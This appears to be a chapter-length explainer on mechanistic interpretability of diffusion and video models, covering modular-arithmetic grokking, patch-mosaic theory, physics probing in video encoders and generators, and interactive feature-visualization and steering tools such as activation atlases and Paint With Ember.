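### Arithmetic with pictures of letters

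Researchers can give a fuller account of a small model trained on a task with a known solution. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a single-block diffusion transformer to add letters. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and sums wrap around at 23, as hours do on a clock. Given pictures of U (20) and F (5), the model has to turn noise into a picture of C (2), because 20 + 5 − 23 = 2.

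In the simplest version, every letter always has the same picture. The model first memorised the sums in its training set and much later, quite suddenly, became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. It suggests that the model has found a general rule, and for this task there is a natural candidate. If each number *x* corresponds to an angle *wx* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/23 for some whole number *k*, adding numbers means adding angles. The sum's position on the circle follows from

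cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a similar formula for the sine. For angles of 90 and 30 degrees, the right-hand side is 0 × 0.87 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees.

The formula uses products of a term for *a* and a term for *b*, and attention can compute them because it multiplies weights by values. Kim and colleagues found that the attention weights and the values contained sines and cosines of the separate numbers, mostly for *k* = 1, 3, 7 and 9. By the next stage, just before the MLP's nonlinear function, products had largely replaced the separate terms.

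To check whether these products encode the sum, they measured the activations along directions associated with the correct answer. The products in the formulas explained 87% to 96% of the variance along these directions for the four values of *k*, and at most 1% for all other values. The coefficients for *k* = 1 also fit the cosine formula, since those of its two products were 138,910 and −139,849, almost equal in size and with the right signs. This evidence comes from reading activations rather than changing them, but such a close match would be hard to explain if the model used a different rule.

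#### When the answer becomes fixed

When each letter had 256 handwritten versions, the single-block model failed to learn the general rule. It reached 94% accuracy on new sums after Kim and colleagues added an extra MLP before the attention step. This MLP grouped different versions of the same letter, so attention could work with letters instead of strokes. A standard model with two blocks also learned the task.

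This version took 50 denoising steps, so Kim and colleagues could test when the answer becomes fixed. They replaced the half-finished picture with a wrong letter, added the amount of noise normal for that step, and let the model continue. Early in the run, the model could still change the letter to the correct one, but from about step 20 it never did. During training, the noisy picture always shows the correct answer to the sum. Once a letter is visible, the model can therefore probably reduce its error by cleaning up that letter, without doing any arithmetic.

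The internal circle also breaks down during the run, as the activations spread from a few values of *k* to many. The point of greatest acceleration in this spread predicted when the model could no longer correct a wrong letter, across models with different numbers of letters and two handwriting datasets (*R*² = 0.84).

This predictor worked only for models that directly predict the clean picture. In a simpler version of the task, a model trained to predict the velocity stopped correcting errors at step 36, but the predictor gave step 1. Many current generators predict the velocity, so the predictor may be of little use for them. The change from choosing the content to refining it may occur more widely. In a preliminary test on a U-Net trained on small photographs, a different measure, based on how well the model separates its categories, predicted the timing of this change to within 6% of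 the run.

### Predicting pictures without naming features

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived a generator's output from two properties of its architecture. They wanted to explain how real generators can draw anything new, given that a network that perfectly minimised its training loss could only reproduce its training pictures.

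For a noisy picture *z*, the best possible estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures *x<sub>i</sub>*, with weights

*w<sub>i</sub>* ∝ exp(−‖*z* − α*x<sub>i</sub>*‖² / 2σ²)

where α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise at that step. Suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 1 and 3. With σ² = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With σ² = 0.25, they are 0.98 and 0.02. As the noise falls, the nearest picture takes over. The sample also moves towards that picture, which increases its weight further, until it becomes an exact copy.

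A convolutional network can't calculate this average because each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input around it (*locality*), and the same weights apply everywhere, so shifting the input just shifts the output (*translation equivariance*). Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate under these limits. It is also a weighted average, but each pixel's estimate averages the central pixels of patches from anywhere in the training pictures, weighted by how closely those patches match the one around that pixel. Different parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training pictures, producing a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

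Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Under the theory, the model can generate any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Black and white stripes two pixels wide qualify because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one, but stripes one pixel wide do not, because only three match. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size, even though the model was trained on only two.

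Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on small networks that generate 32 × 32 pixel pictures. They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and calculated *r*², the share of the variation in the network's pixels that the formula accounts for. The table shows the median *r*² over 100 pictures, next to the result for the perfect denoiser that only memorises.

| Network and training pictures | Local theory | Memorising denoiser |
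|---|---|---|
| ResNet, handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, photographs of objects | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net with attention, photographs of objects | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The memorising denoiser does fairly well on clothing, where many pictures look alike, so the photographs and faces are a stricter test. The theory has one adjustable quantity, the patch size at each step. Kamb and Ganguli set it by comparing the formula with the trained network, and found that it shrinks from a large part of the picture at the start to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. They can't yet predict these sizes. But adjusting one number per step can do little to match the more than 3,000 values in each colour picture, so the agreement is strong evidence for the theory.

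It also explains why the networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of error. The formula produced the same trousers from the same noise. Late in the run, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

Two later papers build on this account. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) develops it using methods from physics, and *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends it to models that generate discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values. According to the second paper, the explanation becomes weaker when the dataset is small and the patches or the set of symbols are large. When a patch covers the whole picture, the model returns to memorising.

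Attention sets a more serious limit on the theory, because it lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. For the U-Net with attention, the largest group of pictures resembled the predicted mosaics but showed a more coherent object, often separated from a smoother background. The theory doesn't predict how attention turns the mosaic into an object. In FLUX, every block has attention, and the picture also depends on a written prompt, which the theory doesn't cover.

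## Do video models represent motion and physical laws?

A model that produces a convincing video of a rolling ball may represent the ball's speed and direction, or it may only reproduce visual patterns common in its training videos. To find out which, researchers look for physical quantities in the activations of two kinds of model. Video encoders turn a video into activations for use in other tasks, much as DINOv2 does for images. Video generators make new videos, usually with a diffusion transformer that denoises all the frames together.

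### Possible and impossible events

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied two families of encoder: V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict activations for hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learned to fill in the missing pixels. They trained linear probes on every layer to recognise impossible events in IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes. In the impossible versions, an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to a different path. Each impossible version differs from its possible counterpart at a single moment, so a probe can't identify it from colours and textures alone.

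In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and rose to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones didn't reliably show one. Probes for detecting shuffled frames also showed this jump, but probes for counting objects or classifying photographs did not. The change may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to the order of events rather than to physics in particular.

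To study exact speeds and directions, Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 short videos of a single ball moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. Before that point, information about direction was tied to particular places in the frame, and a probe trained on one half of the frame worked poorly on the other. In later layers, single patches contained enough information to read the direction, and the probes worked in both halves.

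### The circular code for direction

A single number is a poor code for direction, because 1° and 359° are nearly the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale. V-JEPA 2 instead has many units that each respond most to one direction and gradually less to others. Joseph and colleagues described a unit's activation as

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> cos θ + β<sub>2</sub> sin θ

where θ is the direction of motion and the three coefficients differ between units. Suppose one unit computes cos θ and another computes sin θ. A ball moving at 60° gives (0.5, 0.87), and as its direction turns through 360°, this pair of values traces a circle. The first unit alone can't tell 60° from 300°, since both give 0.5. The preferred directions of the real units cover the whole circle, as they do in a motion-sensitive area of the primate brain.

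Changing the activations within one such circle barely changed the motion direction that a probe decoded. To find out how many dimensions carry the information, the researchers trained a probe, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until they could no longer decode the information. This took roughly 40 to 50 rounds for motion direction and about 20 for the difference between possible and impossible events.

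They then used these probes to steer activations towards 90° for balls moving in all eight directions. A separate probe, trained on other videos, measured the direction after steering. The average distance between its reading and the target fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when they steered with 20 probes, but stayed above 50° with five or fewer. This is good evidence that the code is spread over many dimensions. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses the code, because they measured the effect on a probe's reading, not on anything the encoder does.

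The same problem is more severe in Alam (2026), *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. Alam added a plausibility probe's own direction to the activations of a small VideoMAE, and the probe then classified every video as impossible. Adding a probe's direction raises its score by construction. Intervening after layer 5 had no effect, but this was also inevitable, because the probe uses layer 5 activations, which changes to later layers can't affect.

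### Is there a physics engine inside?

A video game's physics engine stores a few variables for each object and reuses them in every calculation. If V-JEPA 2 worked this way, its representations of physical plausibility and motion might share directions in activation space. Joseph and colleagues measured how much of the plausibility subspace lies within the subspace for direction of motion. Activations in V-JEPA 2 Large have 1,024 dimensions, so a random 128-dimensional subspace would contain 128/1,024 = 12.5% of the plausibility subspace. In the layers where the motion subspace had 128 dimensions, the measured overlap was 12% to 13%, no more than chance.

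The two abilities depend on some of the same attention heads. At the depth where direction becomes readable, some heads attend mostly to patches close in space and time. The researchers blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers and scaled up the remaining attention weights. The table shows how this affected three probes. A time step covers two frames. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

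| Attention blocked | Direction (*R*²) | Possible or impossible | Photograph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Photograph classification barely gets worse, so the damage is specific to tasks that involve time. The third row also separates the two physical abilities better than the overlap does, because performance on plausibility drops almost to chance while direction can still be decoded fairly well. The intervention is drastic, though, because a clip has only eight time steps and a patch near the middle is left able to attend to just one of them.

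Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders use distributed, task-specific representations instead of a physics engine. Their reasons are that direction takes up many dimensions, has no fixed place in the frame, and doesn't share a subspace with the plausibility judgement. They also argue that the model doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, since probes can read both equally early.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they sound. In the acceleration videos, every ball started from rest under a constant force, so its average speed was proportional to its acceleration, and a probe could have predicted one from the other. The lack of overlap doesn't rule out reuse either. A network could use a ball's direction of motion to calculate whether its path is plausible, then store the result along a different direction in activation space, just as a physics engine would store it in a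 new variable. The findings are evidence against the encoder representing physics with a small set of separate variables, but they don't show how it computes plausibility.

### Plausibility inside video generators

Generators are harder to test because they start from noise, so researchers can't simply show them a video of an impossible event. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, solved this by running the sampler backwards. They compressed an existing video into a latent and moved it towards noise in 100 small steps. In the notation used for flow matching, each step of size *h* is

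*z*<sub>*t*+*h*</sub> = *z<sub>t</sub>* + *h* *v*(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *t*)

where *v* is the velocity the network predicts. If an entry of the latent is 2 and the velocity there is −3, a step of 0.01 changes it to 1.97. An exact reversal would need the velocity at the noisier end of the step, which isn't known yet, so the method is approximate. Running the generator forwards from the resulting noise nevertheless recovered the original video with only minor flaws.

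Esmati and colleagues recorded activations during the run and trained linear probes on them to recognise impossible events in IntPhys and a second benchmark, InfLevel. Halfway through the run, probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter generator Wan 2.1 averaged 81.3% accuracy across all blocks, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 Large. The two other generators, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, also beat the encoders. Probes on the compressed videos were only 50% accurate, so the researchers concluded that the transformer itself constructs the information.

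The generators' lead over the encoders depends on the test. On IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the models scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators did no better than the encoders. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter score on the same benchmark, counting a scene as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones, which happens a sixth of the time by chance. With linear probes, LTX-Video scored 50% and the first V-JEPA scored 48%. With probes that use attention to compare moments in the video, LTX-Video scored 48%, V-JEPA 65% and VideoMAE 74%. The encoders may therefore contain more information about physics than a simple average over all patches reveals.

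### Was the information missing from the input?

No layer of a network can contain more information about a video than the network's inputs do. If the transformer can tell possible from impossible videos, the compressed video and the prompt must contain the information it needs, even if a linear probe can't detect it. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for this information in IntPhys videos compressed by Wan 2.1.

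Esmati and colleagues' published code doesn't include their test of the compressed videos, so Ghorbani reconstructed it by averaging each compressed video over time and space, as they had averaged the transformer's activations. The probe stayed at chance here too, but averaging can erase the evidence of the event. Suppose an entry of the latent has the values 1, 1, 0, 0 when an object leaves normally and 1, 0, 1, 0 when it vanishes and reappears. In both cases, the average is 0.5 and the changes between consecutive values add up to −1, but the absolute changes add up to 1 in the first video and 3 in the second.

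Ghorbani divided the frame into a 4 × 4 grid and gave a linear probe the size, but not the sign, of the change in each cell. The probe picked the possible video from a matched pair 78% of the time. Every linear readout Ghorbani tried directly on the same latents, including those that kept frame order, scored between 50% and 55%. The input therefore contains information about plausibility, but not in a form a linear probe can use directly. The transformer still seems to make this information much easier to read. Ghorbani's best probe reached only 62% when it had to judge each video alone.

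### Reading speed and gravity from a generator

A model could recognise an impossible event without representing how fast anything moves. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, therefore tested for physical quantities, using a simulator that provides their exact values. They made 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball flying through the air. They added random noise to each compressed video, rather than reversing the sampler, and ran the generator once, conditioned on the clean first frame and an empty prompt.

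They trained their probes on the average activation of the patches around the object, usually 1% to 2% of all patches. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the generator's input at those positions. The table shows *R*² when the latent is half noise, averaged over ten blocks, with the result for the input in brackets.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 (14B) | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
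| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Horizontal rolling direction | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Angle between colliding balls' paths | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

The gravity result is the most impressive because gravity can't be seen in any single frame. Gravity varied between videos, from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², far below Earth's 9.8. The probes therefore measured how quickly a particular ball's motion changed, which doesn't show that the model represents how things normally fall.

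Several controls support these results. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the correct values among the videos, *R*² fell to about −0.06. The probes predicted less accurately from equally large regions away from the object, and averaging over the whole frame lowered *R*² for gravity in Wan from 0.92 to 0.13. The probes also worked in new scenes, such as when a can replaced the ball or the camera moved, but only after the researchers adjusted the probes' scale and offset using ten new videos. The median *R*² was then 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

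Even when the latent was 99% noise, the activations showed how the ball was rolling. The latent still contains a trace of the finished video at this point, and the transformer can combine that trace across many patches and frames. This also explains why activations for frames before a collision contained information about the speeds after it. The generator processes the whole clip at once, so it can use information from later frames without having to predict them.

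The three studies differ on where and when physical information becomes readable. In V-JEPA 2, direction becomes readable a third of the way through the network. Esmati and colleagues found plausibility most readable in the middle or later blocks of generators, while Kneifl and colleagues could read the quantities they studied from the first few blocks onwards. Esmati and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when they reversed the sampler in 20 steps instead of 100, and concluded that the physical information depends on following the generator's exact path. This can't be true of all physical information, because Kneifl and colleagues read speed and gravity accurately without following that path.

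### Changing the generated motion

If a video model uses the physical information that probes can read from it, changing that information should change the generated motion in the expected way. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time during generation, then used their probes to measure how plausible the new video was. In Wan, noise in early blocks had the largest effect, although the probes read plausibility best from much later blocks. But noise in an early block can damage a video in many ways, so the test doesn't show that these blocks process physical information.

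In a more specific test, Kneifl and colleagues chose 52 random seeds that made a ball roll left in each generator. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they pushed the activations of one block towards a probe's direction for "right". They then used software to track the ball, and compared the results with those from a prompt asking for the ball to roll right and from a push in the opposite direction.

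| Outcome | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after a push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolls right after a new prompt | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Rolls right after the opposite push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rolls left after the opposite push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The first and third rows show that the sign of the push matters, which is much stronger evidence than a probe's reading. In the last row, the opposite push should have kept all these balls rolling left, but in many videos the software could no longer identify a clear direction, probably because the push had damaged the videos.

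It is also unclear whether the push changed a general variable for direction. It used a separate vector for every position in every frame, so it could have just specified where to draw the ball at each moment. When the researchers used the same vector everywhere, the video broke down before the ball changed course. They also had no working method for steering speed or gravity. A convincing test would strengthen a feature for gravity and check that the ball falls faster by the right amount while the rest of the scene stays the same.

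### Why a generator can break laws it seems to know

Most of these experiments gave the model a finished video and tested what it could read from the video. A generator working from a prompt has to create the motion itself. It might accurately represent a ball's speed at every moment and still generate a video in which the ball speeds up for no reason. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read physical states, such as speed, and don't test whether the model represents the laws that connect one state to the next. Training rewards the model for denoising videos well and doesn't directly reward it for obeying those laws. Esmati and colleagues cite evaluations in which generators failed at simple mechanics outside their training data and imitated the closest training example.

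Another explanation is that the model has the right information internally but loses it before the output. Ghorbani tested this on generators of human motion, which produce moving skeletons instead of pixels, so the physics of every intermediate result can be calculated exactly. Ghorbani predicted balance and whether the feet were off the ground, using either the model's current estimate of the finished motion alone or that estimate together with a layer's activations. Adding the activations improved the scores by at most 0.01, both for balance (measured by *R*²) and for the feet (measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the finished motion showed a body floating above the floor, the estimate often already showed this a fifth of the way through the run.

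The exception was how fast a jumping body falls. In one model, adding the activations at that early point raised *R*² from 0.35 to 0.43, but this gain had almost disappeared by 60% of the run, as the estimate improved. The activations in these models briefly contained more information about physics than the estimates did, but for most of the properties tested, the errors were as visible in the estimate as in the activations. Ghorbani didn't run this comparison on a video generator.

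## What do interactive demonstrations of these findings show?

Researchers who study vision models often publish interactive tools with their results, because people can check many of the claims by eye. Some tools only let visitors browse what a model has learned, for example by looking at the images that activate a unit said to detect cars. Others let visitors change what a model draws, so they can add a feature said to produce tiger stripes to a picture and see whether stripes appear.

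### DeepDream

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described a way to exaggerate whatever a classifier detects in a photograph by changing the pixels to increase the activations in a chosen layer. One way is to increase the sum of the squared activations, which pushes each unit in proportion to its current activation. If a cloud activates a bird unit at 3 and a dog unit at 1, the push towards birds is three times as strong. The cloud then looks a little more like a bird, which activates the bird unit even more, and eventually a detailed bird appears. Choosing an early layer adds strokes and simple ornaments, while choosing a later layer adds whole objects.

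Google Research's *DeepDream* code release let people supply their own picture and choose the layers, the number of repetitions and how far to zoom in. The results depend heavily on the starting picture. Horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves with birds and insects.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also made pictures of single categories, starting from noise. Their pictures of dumbbells always included a muscular arm, and the researchers suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without one. Confirming this would require testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms.

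### Activation atlases

An *activation atlas* gives an overview of a whole layer instead of one picture or unit. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made atlases of InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the layer's activation at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the activations on a flat map with UMAP, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together.
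3. Divide the map into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. For each average, make an artificial image that produces a similar activation, and show it in the cell.

The last step is feature visualization for a direction *v* instead of a unit. Carter and colleagues found it helpful to maximise

(*h* · *v*)<sup>*n*+1</sup> / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *h* is the image's activation. This is the dot product of the two multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between them, so it favours activations that point the right way over those that are merely large. Suppose *v* is (1, 0). The activation (4, 3) has a higher dot product with it than (3, 0) does, 4 against 3. With *n* = 2, however, (4, 3) scores only 4 × 0.8² = 2.56, while (3, 0) still scores 3.

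Each cell is also labeled with the category that its activations support most. Each unit's contribution to a category's score is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation, and the support is the sum of these contributions. For example, if two units have activations of 2 and 1, and their rates for "wok" are 0.5 and −0.2, together they contribute 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the "wok" score. In early layers, these contributions are tiny and the labels are fairly arbitrary.

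Visitors can compare layers to see how the network combines features. In a middle layer, sand and water appear in separate areas that both support "sandbar", and in a later layer they appear together in a single area. Visitors can also highlight the cells that support one category. The cells for "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water, although the windows support "streetcar" even more.

#### Noodles and woks

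The most useful atlases compare two categories by arranging cells according to which one they support. In the atlas for frying pans and woks, noodles appear on the wok side. This suggested testing whether pasting a picture of noodles into a corner of a frying-pan photograph would change the label. Carter and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two other comparisons.

| Photograph | Object added | Label it favours | Likely reason |
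|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | Training photographs of woks show noodles more often |
| Snorkel | Something round and metallic, like a steam locomotive | Scuba diver | The same feature detects air tanks |
| Grey whale | Baseball | Great white shark | Red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth |

OpenAI, which worked on the atlases with Google, reports that the noodles fooled the model 45% of the time and that some other patches did so up to 93% of the time. Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs of the original category. They compared them with patches of random noise to check whether the patches worked only by covering part of the object. The patches changed the model's label to the intended one for about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each.

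These tests make the atlas more convincing than a gallery of images would be, because Carter and colleagues used it to predict a specific error and then confirmed the error with photographs. The noodles and the baseball cause different kinds of error. Noodles really do appear with woks, so the network has learned a correlation that is true but unreliable. The baseball causes an error because one feature responds to two things that look alike. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they point out that many comparisons reveal no such weakness.

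The map can be misleading. An average may not resemble any of the activations in its cell. For example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) average to (2, 2), which could look like a mixture that the network never produces. The layout also depends on UMAP's settings, and the same feature can appear in different places on the maps of two layers. Carter and colleagues trace a path through the fruit area along which the number of fruits seems to increase, but they drew the path on the flat map afterwards, so it is weak evidence that the network has a direction for number.

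### Looking up a unit or feature

OpenAI's *Microscope* gives every unit in the main layers of eight commonly studied vision models (nine elsewhere in the announcement) its own web address, with ready-made visualizations. OpenAI uses the example of a claim that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars and gets its input from a wheel detector (unit 373) and a window detector (unit 237) in the layer before. A reader can open all three and judge whether the names fit. The addresses also identify the exact model, which is useful because there are five versions of InceptionV1.

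Visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, so few people would do it just to check somebody else's claim. Microscope cuts the time it takes to look at a unit from minutes to seconds, and OpenAI says this speed helped its researchers discover the high-low frequency detectors. Images can confirm that a unit responds to wheels, but confirming that the car unit gets its input from the wheel unit requires checking the weights.

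*DinoVision* (2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, is an interactive map of the 32,000 sparse features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. Each feature is a point on a UMAP, and larger points mark features that are active more often and more strongly. Lines connect features that tend to be active together. Clicking on a point opens the pictures that activate the feature most, with a heat map over the 256 patches and separate readings for the CLS token and the four registers.

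The separate readings matter because a heat map of the patches alone would miss features that are active only on other tokens. These include the register features, some of which represent artistic style or wide-angle distortion. Fel and colleagues found only one feature specific to the CLS token.

They also warn that heat maps can mislead, and give the "Elsewhere" features as an example. DinoVision shows only recorded activations, so a visitor can't hide the rabbit to see whether such a feature stops activating. It is good for finding features worth studying, but finding out what activates them takes an experiment.

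### Editing a picture through CLIP

Some image generators can draw a picture from a CLIP vector instead of a written prompt. Daujotas (2024) used one of them, Kandinsky 2.2, to build an image editor, described in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Daujotas trained an SAE with 163,840 features on the CLIP vectors of 1.4 million photographs. About 58,000 of the features were active on at least one photograph.

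In the interactive editor, users start with a picture and raise or lower the strengths of its features. This changes the vector that represents the picture, and the image model Kandinsky generates a new picture from the result. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses some information about how the picture looks, so the editor adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the vector. Users can change the time of day or the number of subjects, or transfer a subject from one photograph to another.

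To preview a feature, the editor adds it to a standard picture at 7.5 times its highest recorded strength. Daujotas counted how often this worked, which is unusual for a demonstration. A person looked at 200 randomly chosen previews and judged that 88% clearly showed the intended change. Some features barely changed the picture, and these tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. In a random sample of 200 automatic labels, 63% were good or great explanations.

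The figures measure whether a person accepts a preview or a label, which is easier than naming the feature without help. The edited images depend on Kandinsky as well as CLIP, because Kandinsky generates them from vectors that may not correspond to any real photograph. One reader who tried the editor reported that changing features tended to quickly produce broken results. The same reader found a feature, labelled "Harmful stereotypes" by the automatic system, that seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses.

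A picture often activates many similar features, such as several for cats, and adjusting them one by one is tedious. Daujotas's follow-up, *Case Study* (2024), gave visitors a single control for each group of related features. The same controls worked in another generator, Stable Cascade. CLIP represents the whole picture as one vector, so a visitor can add a dog but can't choose where it goes.

### Painting features into SDXL Turbo

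An application from EPFL, a Swiss university, contains the more than 20,000 sparse features from the SDXL Turbo study. After generating a picture from a prompt, a visitor can see where features are active in each of the four blocks and look up the images that activate a feature most. The visitor can also paint a feature onto a chosen part of the picture, as visitors could paint objects into a GAN's scenes with the earlier tool. In the version for the original SDXL, the visitor also chooses the denoising steps at which the feature is added.

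According to the project's page, Surkov and colleagues' *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the application previews a feature by running the generator with an empty prompt and switching off all the other features in the same block. Features from the composition block produce recognisable pictures, and features from the style block produce textures. This method removes the prompt's influence but puts the generator in an unusual state, so the preview may differ from what the feature does in an ordinary picture.

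Surkov and colleagues suggest starting with a few features, such as "tiger stripes", "fur" and "evil". They warn that "not all brushes mix well with all images". A visitor can find such failures by trying other prompts, which isn't possible with the examples printed in a paper.

### Attention heads that draw horns

*Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) lets visitors change the output of attention heads rather than sparse features. It shows the output of each cross-attention head in a U-Net generator at each patch. A visitor selects heads, patches and denoising steps, then either multiplies the heads' output by a chosen number or replaces it with their output for a different prompt.

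Using the tool, Grabe and colleagues found two heads in layer 9 that draw a unicorn's horn. Multiplying their output by zero removed the horn, and increasing it made the horn more prominent. Changing their output also affected the horns of other animals, so the heads aren't specific to unicorns. When they gave these heads the word "unicorn" while the generator was drawing a Pegasus, the Pegasus grew a horn. Reducing the output of a head in layer 8 removed the wings and left an ordinary horse.

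Removing the horn is better evidence than adding one because it shows that the generator needed these heads to draw the horn in an ordinary picture. The demonstration doesn't show what else these heads draw, give a success rate over many prompts and random seeds, or compare these heads with other pairs.

Visitors can also apply a change to only some of the generation steps. Grabe and colleagues gave the two heads the word "unicorn" for more and more steps while the generator drew a horse, and watched the horn gradually form. This resembles the experiments that switch prompts partway through generation, but it shows the effect in images and lacks the hundreds of repetitions used to produce those experiments' curves.

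### Paint With Ember

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the most elaborate of these tools, *Paint With Ember*. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes how users compose a picture by painting on a canvas instead of writing a prompt. The tool uses SDXL Turbo and changes activations in down.2.1, the block that determines the overall composition. These activations form a 16 × 16 grid of patches.

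Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE with 10,240 features on this block, with an average of ten active per patch. Hundreds of different features can be active in one picture, far too many to paint with. The tool therefore combines them into a few *concepts* using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). If *F* is the table of feature strengths, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature, NMF looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

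*F* ≈ *WH*

*W* contains the strength of each concept in each patch, and *H* contains the weight of each feature in each concept. No entry in either table can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. With 256 patches and five concepts, *W* has 1,280 entries, while *F* has more than 2.6 million. Goodfire found that three to eight concepts usually gave the most intuitive division. For one picture, the three concepts were a galloping horse, a grassy field and background trees.

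Everything a visitor does on the canvas changes one of these two tables.

| Action | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Painting a concept | Sets its strength in the chosen patches |
| Dragging it | Moves its strengths to other patches |
| Erasing it | Sets its strength in the chosen patches to zero |
| Making it stronger or weaker overall | Multiplies its strength in every patch by the same number |
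| Reweighting its features | Changes the weights that define the concept |

Suppose a boat concept has a weight of 2 for a "sailboat" feature and 1 for a "hull" feature (these numbers are invented). Painting the boat onto a patch at strength 3 gives the patch feature strengths of 6 and 3. Dragging the boat away moves both values to another patch. If the visitor instead lowers the "sailboat" weight to 0.5, the strengths become 1.5 and 3, and the "sailboat" strength also falls to a quarter of its previous value in every other patch with a boat. The generator then draws a picture from the activations corresponding to the new strengths.

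The features are the same for every picture, but NMF computes new concepts for each one, so "dog" in one picture can be a different mixture of features from "dog" in another.

#### What Goodfire found

Some features respond to specific things, such as Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and the film character Buzz Lightyear. Goodfire had expected this early part of the network to have only general features, and later layers to add details. This pattern does seem to hold for particular people, whom the block represents with general features for faces. Goodfire suggests that some things are so distinctive, or so common in the training data of the generator or the SAE, that they get their own features.

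Other features represent position. One is active only in the four corners of a picture and another only along the top edge. SDXL Turbo receives no explicit information about where each patch is, so it must compute this internally. DINOv2, a very different model, also has features for position.

The most interesting features represent actions. Painting a "fighting" feature between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth. A feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress makes a monkey touch its face with its own paws rather than human hands, and makes a figure from the game Minecraft use its block-shaped arms.

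Goodfire concludes that the generator has learned to apply actions to different subjects. The pictures support this, but the adaptation probably happens in later layers, which combine the painted feature with the rest of the scene. The doors in the GAN experiments similarly adapted to their surroundings. Goodfire doesn't report how often the action features work or whether the generator can draw a fight from an ordinary prompt without them.

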